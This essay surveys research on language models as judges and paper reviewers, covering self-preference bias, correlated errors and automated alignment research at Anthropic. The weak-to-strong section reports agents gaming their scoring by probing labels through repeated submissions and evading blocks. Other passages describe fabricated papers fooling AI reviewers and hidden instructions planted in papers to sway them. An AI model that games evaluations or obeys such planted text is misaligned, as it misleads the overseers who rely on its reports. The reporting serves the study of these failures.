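Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose the better of two summaries, one of them its own, without being told which was its own. All three favoured their own summaries. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the versions that recognised it best also preferred it most, which suggested that recognition causes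 the preference.

The evidence for bias rested partly on a consistency argument. If model A's summaries deserve to beat model B's 70% of the time, A should award itself 70% of the comparisons and B should award itself 30%. In the experiment, the two figures totalled more than 100%. But this can happen without favouritism. Suppose A deserves to win 90% of the time and judges perfectly, while B chooses at random. A then awards itself 90% and B awards itself 50%, for a total of 140%. Llama 2 was not far from choosing at random, since it reversed its choice 89% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries.

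Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, dealt with quality by having three other language models compare the same answers. They treated the average of those verdicts as the gold judgment and defined the DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) as

DBG = (share of comparisons the judge awards itself) − (share the gold judges award it).

A large Qwen model, for example, preferred its own answers to those of a large Llama model 52.3% of the time. Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time, which made Qwen look slightly biased. But the gold judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers. In a separate check, the gold judges agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons, so a difference of two points means little.

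By this measure, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters had a bias of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models judge more fairly. But random choices would produce the same pattern, because a small model should lose nearly every comparison with a large one, yet would pick itself half the time if it chose at random.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested that explanation with a method they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline.

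1. Find questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference answer.
2. Measure the probability that the judge votes for its own bad answer over the reference.
3. Swap in another model's bad answer to the same question and measure the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

A judge that is merely confused by a question should vote for its own bad answer about as often as for another model's, so any difference is a better sign of favouritism. The researchers reran experiments from four earlier papers, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the measured bias remained, and about half of the individual results lost their statistical significance. The tiny Qwen model voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, which is about chance, and did the same for other models' inferior answers. On news summaries like those in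 the 2024 study, GPT-4 voted for its own poor summaries about 18 to 23 percentage points less often than for other models', although there were only 59 examples from one news source and 104 from the other.

The average conceals some models that do favour themselves. The clearest pattern was among Qwen models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Size of Qwen model, in parameters | Questions it got wrong | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over votes for other models' wrong answers |
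|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 173 | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7 billion | 111 | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14 billion | 70 | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32 billion | 66 | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72 billion | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

This is the opposite of the earlier finding about size. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but more strongly favoured the ones they did make. A judge may prefer its own wrong answer because its own reasoning led to it, whereas the other model made a different mistake. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues looked only at cases where both models gave the same wrong answer, and the results were similar but noisier.

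The raw rates matter as well as the excess when choosing a reviewer. The largest Qwen model voted for other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. Most of its errors come from uncertainty, but a reviewer like that would still miss many faults, whoever had written the work.

### Checklists and medical answers

Choosing the better of two summaries leaves a lot of room for taste, so a checklist might reduce a model's bias toward its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judge models whether outputs met specific requirements that a program could check, such as containing no commas or passing a particular programming test. For requirements that an output had failed, they compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own output with how often it wrongly passed the output of unrelated models.

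On the programming tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failing code as other models' failing code, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it judged 97% of the tests correctly. With so few errors overall, even a modest number about its own code produces a large ratio. Errors in a strong model's code may also be harder to spot than errors in a weak model's. On the simpler writing instructions, most ratios were close to 1, and only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically significant bias.

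Pombal and colleagues also had the judges grade medical conversations. The requirements there were more subjective, and the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Two Llama judges graded their own output more strictly than that of unrelated models. A committee of five models from different families reduced the bias on the writing instructions but did not eliminate it.

The strongest recent evidence of bias comes from Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight current models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The researchers kept the answer fixed and changed the judge:

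bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote the answer).

If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fifth on average, the model's bias is two places. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. Removing the grading criteria left the average almost unchanged at 1.26. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by 0.09 places, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

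Some of the smaller effects could still be noise. A judge that ranked the answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. Answers from the smallest Qwen model usually came near the bottom, so careless ranking alone would move them up and may explain all of its bias of 0.32 places. Noise cannot explain the bias of GPT-5.6 Sol, which placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average while the other judges placed them at about 4.7. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second, so its bias of 0.97 places was close to the maximum possible.

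The study cannot show that the other judges were right, because its physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. A model that gives a lot of weight to thoroughness will write thorough answers and then rank them highly. That standard is consistent and might be a good one, but the model's approval of its own work then adds little information beyond the fact that it produced the work.

Style may account for much of this. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no writing, in which ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 and then rated one another's choices. The average preference for a model's own choices was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, after the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges and left out two judges that gave nearly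 everything the same scores. Chen and colleagues had found in *Beyond the Surface* that rewriting both models' answers in one style cut a small Llama model's bias from 18.7 points to 7.2.

Results also differ by task. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, compared the judges with human raters and unrelated models, and found that most favoured their own model or a closely related one. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own family.

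### The same code in two conversations

All of these studies compare different pieces of work or different judges. Self-attribution bias can occur with one judge and one piece of work, when a model rates the work more favourably because the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier work.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real software bugs and score how likely their patches were to be correct. They checked the patches with each project's tests. When GPT-5 saw its patch in a fresh context, as part of a user's message, its scores had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that it ranked a working patch above a broken one in 99 of 100 pairs. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in an earlier reply and the user then asked for a score, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and scored the patch in a single reply. Most of the drop came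 from higher scores for broken patches.

Like the blind spot in self-correction, this effect depends on where the work appears in the conversation. Telling a model in a fresh context that it wrote a patch usually changed the average score by at most half a point out of ten. Chae and colleagues did find a consistent effect from labels. Calling a set of story ingredients "your own selection" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 on the seven-point scale. When they repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the feasibility score. Leaving out the author's name is still sensible, but moving the work to a new conversation matters more.

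Claude Sonnet 4 scored GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99, even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. A developer who tested a self-reviewing coding assistant on another model's code would therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own.

### Different models, similar mistakes

If another model does the judging, one from the same family is a poor choice. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from each of four open families, and no model judged its own answers. Judges still gave their own family's answers between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. The effect remained after controlling for human opinions of quality. Judges predicted their own family's text more easily, assigning each token about twice the probability they gave to tokens in unrelated models' text, and this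 familiarity statistically accounted for 61% of the effect.

A judge from another company can have the same bias if its mistakes are similar to those of the model it judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark free-text answers to hard exam questions without seeing the solutions. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, whether or not those models were from the same family, and this held after controlling for accuracy.

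More capable models also made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend across more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A model used as a judge therefore overrates weaker models, because it marks their wrong answers as right when it would have given the same answers.

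Later studies found similar overlaps in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 gave the correct answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

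Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of judges loses in this way. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families had to decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. That makes the nine worth about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2 judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, far more often than the 0.02% expected from independent judges.

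"Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and many of the questions were ambiguous. Ambiguity does not explain most of the problem, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. Using models from different developers did not help much either. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

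### What a second critic adds

Suppose two critics each miss 20% of the faults in a piece of research, and a fault gets through only if both miss it. If p is the share each critic misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ·p(1 − p).

If two critics each miss 20% of faults and are independent, ρ is zero and the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. With a correlation of 0.6, that chance rises to 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 13.6%. Out of 100 faults, the first critic misses 20. An independent second critic would catch 16 of those, but the correlated one would catch only six or seven.

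A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on a general benchmark and 0.60 on one about safety. On the general benchmark, they were right 91% to 93% of the time, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The table applies several measured correlations to the two imaginary critics.

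| Correlation between misses | Where the figure comes from | Faults that both critics miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent critics | 4.0% |
| 0.07 | A leading model and a small open model, in Hossain and colleagues | 5.1% |
| 0.39 | The average pair of judges in Kohli | 10.2% |
| 0.60 | GPT, Claude and Grok on safety, in Hossain and colleagues | 13.6% |
| 1 | Two critics that always miss the same faults | 20.0% |

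The small open models in the second row make more mistakes, so it would be more realistic to suppose that such a critic misses 35% of faults. When the critics miss different shares p and q, the formula becomes

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)·q(1 − q)),

which gives 8.3%. On these assumptions, the weaker critic would be a better addition than a second leading model. It would probably raise more false alarms too, and someone would have to deal with them.

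Real panels show the same trade-off. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, a majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on the general benchmark, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. But on the safety benchmark, the mixed panel scored 71.3% against 68.0%. These correlations also come from choices between two short answers, and they could be higher or lower when models look for faults in research.

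### What a fresh context repairs

Starting a new conversation is the easiest of these remedies because it doesn't need a second model. In the code reviews by Khullar and colleagues, it brought GPT-5's AUROC back to 0.99. An automated researcher loses accuracy unnecessarily if it reviews its experiments in the conversation where it designed them.

A model still favors its own kind of answer in a new conversation. The models that served as judges in the medical study saw finished answers with no names attached, and they still ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher. A model's knowledge and standards also stay the same in a new conversation. If it accepts a weak baseline when it designs an experiment, it may well accept the same baseline when it reviews the results later, and so may a leading model from another company.

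## Language models as reviewers of scientific papers

Researchers have tested whether language models can find errors in papers, predict whether a conference will accept them, and help human reviewers. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a model may predict acceptance only by recognizing what popular papers look like, or make a review clearer without detecting a serious flaw in the paper's main experiment.

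### Real errors in published papers

Finding errors matters most for correcting research. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a test built from 83 recent papers in ten fields. The papers contained 91 errors that their own authors had acknowledged, each serious enough to need an erratum or a retraction. Each model received a paper's full text and images and had to list every error and its location.

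The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors (its recall), but only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list (its precision). The runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 10.1% of the errors. When Son and colleagues ran each model eight times, the models rarely found the same errors again.

Scores have since risen a lot, though by less than the most quoted comparison suggests. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) describes PAT, an agent that divides a paper into segments and uses more computation on the harder ones. Separate agents review the segments, and a final agent merges their reports and searches the web to catch anything they made up. The team tested PAT on 29 SPOT errors, all in the equations or proofs of maths and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 on its own and 26 as part of PAT. In one paper,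 Gemini alone accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

Jayaram and colleagues list their two scores, 55.2% and 89.7%, beside the original 21.1%. But the original score covers all 91 errors, including 27 duplicated images, a type of error o3 never found in four tries. o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs in at least one of four tries. The Google team also acknowledges using a more lenient grader, and it did not report precision. Models have clearly become better at checking proofs, but there seems to be no newer score for the full set of errors.

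### Why false alarms matter

Serious errors are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 claims in a body of research contain a serious error. If a model reviewer catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound claims, it raises 5 true alarms and about 50 false ones (5% of 990). Someone then has to investigate about eleven alarms, on average, to find one error.

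In general, if e is the share of claims with errors, r the share of errors the reviewer catches, and f the share of sound claims it flags, then

precision = r·e / (r·e + f·(1 − e)).

If the reviewer caught nine errors instead of five, precision would rise from 9% to 15%. If it still caught five but flagged only 1% of the sound claims, precision would rise to 34%. Developers usually advertise the share of errors caught, but when errors are rare, the usefulness of the results depends more on the false-alarm rate.

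Running a model many times finds more errors but also gives people more suggestions to check. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten problems per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. After ten runs, a person has about 100 suggestions to read for one critical error.

Precision looks much higher when small mistakes count. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published papers from a journal and two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, and a second tried to remove false alarms. The checker flagged possible mistakes in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper. The researchers examined 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

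Much of the gap between 83.2% and 6.1% comes from what each team counted as an error. Bianchi and colleagues counted any real mistake, including wrong cross-references and slips in formulas, and such mistakes are common. SPOT counted only errors that a paper's authors had acknowledged and treated every other flag as false. Son's team thought o3 was unlikely to have found real errors beyond the acknowledged ones, but if a typical paper contains several mistakes, some of the o3 flags scored as false were probably correct.

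The people who built the checker also confirmed the 263 mistakes, so proponents were judging their own method. They rated 86 of the mistakes as substantive, even though the sample included only papers that the checker had flagged as containing at least one substantive mistake. A reader who cares only about errors that change a result therefore has to discard most of the correct flags.

### Planted errors

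Confirmed errors are scarce, so most recent tests use planted ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 new preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors affected citations, arithmetic, mathematics and general consistency, and ranged from a flipped sign on a minor term to an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper. The team also had the AI reviewers read an unaltered copy of each paper to measure false alarms.

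In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues tested several review tools across eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. One of the tools was OpenAIReview, an open-source program that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first errors were too easy to find, and the test became hard only when he also deleted information, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure.

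The largest set of planted errors comes from *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* by Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026). They planted 783 errors in papers from one year of AAAI, a large AI conference, to test a review system they had built for the following year's conference.

| Test | Errors | Best reviewer | Errors caught | Flags judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real, ten fields | o3 | 21.1% | 93.9%, probably too high |
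| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real, equations and proofs | PAT | 89.7% | Not reported |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted, AI papers | GPT-5 checker | 60.0% | 16.8%, on real papers |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 planted, AI papers | AAAI system | 63.9% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | Not measured |
| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | Not measured |
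| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted, machine learning | GPT-5.5 with long instructions | 81.1% | 13.0%, on clean copies |

Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so current scores are probably higher. Language models wrote many of the planted errors, and these may be the kinds of error that other language models notice easily. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand, seven were doubtful or not errors, so a perfect reviewer would have scored below 100%.

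The instructions made a large difference. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 caught 63.9% of the errors when Zubeldia and colleagues asked only for a referee report, and 81.1% when they gave it 978 lines of instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 11.1% to 51.1%. Access to tools helped less reliably. In the astrophysics test, a Claude agent could download the papers that a preprint cited, but never did.

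OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 real conference reviews, caught only 1.7% of the machine learning errors. It had learned to write text that looks like a review, which is evidently a different skill from finding errors.

Zubeldia's team was also promoting its own review system, SKEPTHICAL, and used that system's mathematics module to decide whether competing systems' objections to equations were valid. To its credit, the team reported that GPT-5.5 alone did about as well as SKEPTHICAL on machine learning papers. Objections to equations were the least reliable kind, and the module rejected two-thirds of those the leading systems made on the clean machine learning papers.

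Litvak found that 11 systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors he had introduced, while the best single system caught 71. If the systems had made their mistakes independently, together they would have missed almost nothing. All seven errors they missed were omissions. In one paper, he had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure, so the researchers might have reported only selected results. No system flagged the omission. Combining systems also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

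A system may also detect an error but leave it out of its review. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports that its best system, a small model, detected only 27% of planted errors in findings, results and conclusions. Some of the others appeared in its working notes but not in its review. The AAAI system's separate stage for judging a paper's significance caught 53.3% of significance errors, but the final reviews included only 44.8%.

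Human reviewers also miss many flaws. In *PRISM*, Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026) combined the flaws that human and model reviewers had raised in conference papers and had a model discard the invalid ones. The human reviewers had raised 31% of the remaining critical flaws. Among the automated systems, DeepReview had raised 35% and CycleReviewer 22%. The combined list excludes any flaw that every reviewer missed.

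### Predicting which papers people will accept

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether model reviewers make more comments on weaker papers, using pairs of strong and weak papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. The figure was 94% when human review scores defined quality, but 66% when the pairs compared papers that the conferences had highlighted with papers they had rejected.

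These were easy comparisons, because the researchers chose papers from the top and bottom. The papers were also several years old, and a model may have learned from its training data which ones became famous. Acceptance is a noisy target. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, two independent committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers.

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, accepted papers with AI systems as their main authors and used three models as reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models scored 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. GPT-5 gave an average of 2.3, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2, and the average correlation between two models' scores was 0.48. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with the best model scores. GPT-5's scores differed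 from the experts' scores by 0.91 on average, and Gemini's by 2.73.

Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the paper showed only the good results. The models did catch some plain contradictions, such as an abstract that named a different top result than the body did. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) describes a similar leniency, with models giving much the same evaluation to papers of different quality.

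Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, exploited this leniency by having GPT-5 write papers about experiments that nobody had run. Three OpenAI models reviewed the papers. The researchers used 200 real ICLR submissions to set a threshold that would roughly reproduce the conference's acceptance rate of 32%. When GPT-5 claimed extraordinary improvements in the fake papers, 67% passed, and 82% passed with a slightly lower threshold.

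The reviewers sometimes flagged papers as suspect and accepted them anyway. For the papers with extraordinary results, o3 flagged integrity concerns in 38% of cases but still gave a third of those papers an acceptable score. Jiang and colleagues then had the models only classify papers as fabricated or not, using a set that was half real and half fake. o3 flagged 98% of the fake papers and 84% of the real ones, so its flag is almost no help in telling them apart.

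The reviewers were models from 2025 that could read the papers but not run any code, and the study had no human reviewers for comparison. People also find it hard to spot invented data in a well-written paper. Even so, the fake papers did better than genuine submissions had, which suggests that the models gave too much credit for impressive claims.

Authors can also try to influence a model reviewer by hiding instructions in a paper where a person won't notice them. A model that follows these instructions is no longer an outside critic, regardless of which company built it. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) notes that hidden instructions turned up in papers at ICML, another large machine learning conference, in 2025. The Agents4Science organisers found hidden instructions in two submissions and accepted neither. In a controlled experiment, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that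 leading models were still susceptible to them.

### Helping human reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-controlled field trial. At ICLR 2025, the researchers randomly selected about half of 44,831 human reviews to receive private feedback from an AI system. The system pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. It did not suggest new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore its feedback.

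Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which and preferred the revised version 89% of the time, but the sample included only reviewers who had followed most of the advice. Authors and reviewers also wrote slightly longer replies to each other. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial shows that models can make reviews more specific, but it did not measure whether anyone found more errors.

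For its 2026 conference, AAAI added a clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar each. They contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses to a survey, in which respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The largest advantage was in spotting technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. Respondents also thought that the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more than the human ones did and contained more technical errors of their own.

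Among the reviewers and senior committee members who answered, 47% said the AI had found problems that a person would have had difficulty catching, but 49% said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers, perhaps because the AI review could not give them a bad score.

ICML and STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, instead let authors run PAT, with an earlier Gemini model, on their papers before the 2026 submission deadlines. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35% said PAT had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% said they had run new experiments because of it. One author reported a simple bug that "evaded us for months". However, only 65% said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

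These authors were proponents correcting their own work with outside help, before anyone else had seen the mistake. Private review makes that easier because nobody has to admit the mistake in public. The survey probably overstates the benefit, since authors who found the tool useless had less reason to reply.

Many reviewers already use language models without permission. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, a detection company flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated, and several conferences have responded with bans and detection. Jayaram and colleagues say that these reviews broke the conference's rules. If the detector is roughly right, an author who receives four reviews may get fewer than four independent opinions, because different models often make the same mistakes.

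### The faults that matter in alignment research

Nobody seems to have published a test of model reviewers on alignment or interpretability papers. The machine learning papers in the planted-error tests are the closest substitute. Results on those papers suggest that a current model would be useful for checking a theorem like the faulty one about prover-estimator debate.

Nguyen and colleagues found that models were better at catching errors in arguments than in equations. Their best system caught 85% of the errors in experimental design or analysis and 83% of the false claims, but only 47% of small changes to the mathematics. A changed subscript is easy to overlook in a long paper, while a false claim often conflicts with something else on the page.

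Models also take baselines into account when reviewing papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that weak comparisons with baselines were an especially common complaint in model reviews. In *BadScientist*, cherry-picked comparisons were the least successful form of deception, and only 32% of the papers that used them passed the stricter threshold.

A general request for more baselines would have done little to improve Kantamneni and Engels's work on sparse autoencoders. They already had baselines, and a useful reviewer would have had to ask for a specific one that could use every token. Zubeldia and colleagues left missing controls and inadequate experiments out of their benchmark because such faults generally have no clear right answer. Only two of the 91 errors in SPOT concerned the set-up of an experiment.

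Some exaggerated claims are harder to catch than others. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) creates exaggerated claims by, for example, changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". A careful reader can catch that by checking the results. Redwood's first paper on its injury classifier was similar. Its own numbers were modest, so a language model reviewer might well have questioned its success, as Habryka did.

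Nothing in the original paper on contrast-consistent search contradicted the claim that the method finds a model's knowledge. Critics of the method had to devise new experiments, and critics of causal tracing had to take new measurements. Planted errors don't test whether a reviewer can devise such experiments or measurements, because they are changes or deletions in the text, which a reviewer can in principle detect by reading.

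Giving models the original papers and checking whether they raise the same objections would be inconclusive, because their training data probably include the published criticisms of well-known alignment methods. Zubeldia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 caught 58% of the citation errors in machine learning papers but only 18% in astrophysics papers, apparently because it had learned more of the machine learning literature in training. A fair test would need papers whose faults came to light after the model's training, and critics took about a year to find the faults in the four cases of outside criticism described earlier.

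## Automated research pipelines as proponents of their own results

An automated research pipeline is a system of AI agents that proposes, runs and writes up research with little human input. Its proponents are the agents that invent a method and the people who built the pipeline and hope it works. Either group could report that a method is weaker than it looked, and readers of the final paper may not be able to tell which group did.

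The best-documented examples in alignment are two studies that Anthropic published in 2026. In both, Claude agents did the research and people wrote the published account.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model stands in for people who may later have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. On the main task, the student had to learn from the teacher's unreliable labels which of two chat replies was better.

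The researchers scored each method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% after training on correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

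The human score is a weak baseline because the people who produced it had also built the pipeline, and they only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring any number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, so some of the agents' 0.97 score probably comes from selecting answers that scored well by chance.

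The agents also gamed the evaluation in several ways.

- On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, and on coding problems they worked out which model had written each solution and how reliable that model was.
- They tried many random starting points, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one.
- They changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. They used this on the five answers they were least sure of.
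- When they had to judge whether a program was correct, they ran it against tests they had written, bypassing both the teacher and the student.

None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the authors tried to block them. Limiting submissions worked only with a very strict limit of around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account for the public, reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries. The correction therefore came from people, who could catch only the tricks they recognised.

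Testing on data from a different source is a common safeguard against shortcuts, but on the maths and coding tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the data passed that test too. Wen and colleagues recommended trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, and did so with two methods discovered on the chat task. They allowed some retuning but no changes to the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding.

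The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected they had implemented it poorly. Anthropic's shorter account calls this idea the agents' "most effective method", but according to the full write-up it had scored 0.78, well below the record of 0.97. The strongest method may therefore never have been tested on a production model.

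Another of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, relied on contrast-consistent search (CCS). The write-up describes the CCS probe as finding a "truth direction", but outside critics had already undermined that interpretation. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a probe can find some other feature instead. The method can still work, because it compares the probe with the teacher's labels and the final score depends on the correct labels.

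### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

In August Anthropic published the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in which agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour. It had stronger safeguards than the April study. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

1. Four other agents surveyed the research literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods.
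2. Each of the five researcher agents chose a method and described it in a short paper that contained no results.
3. One checker read the agent's code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. Another rejected the method if the paper did not match the code.
4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scored the model and posted the result, with the paper unchanged, where all five agents could see it. The agent then started again in a new session, with notes on what it had already tried.

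Each problem had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

It combined these figures using their geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another would score √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. If it closed 90% on the first and none on the second, it would score zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving only its easiest benchmark.

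Freezing the papers stopped the agents from inventing a rationale for a method after seeing its result. Registered reports do something similar for human researchers, but a journal that accepts one also commits to publishing the result, whatever it is. In the Anthropic study, the agents shared all their results with one another, but the human researchers still chose which methods to report after the methods had been scored.

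The researchers kept one further benchmark for each problem hidden from the agents, under a separate user account. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten problems. This is good evidence of real improvement, though some of the hidden benchmarks resembled the visible ones. For power seeking, the hidden test used different games from the same collection, and for privacy it used a different part of the same benchmark.

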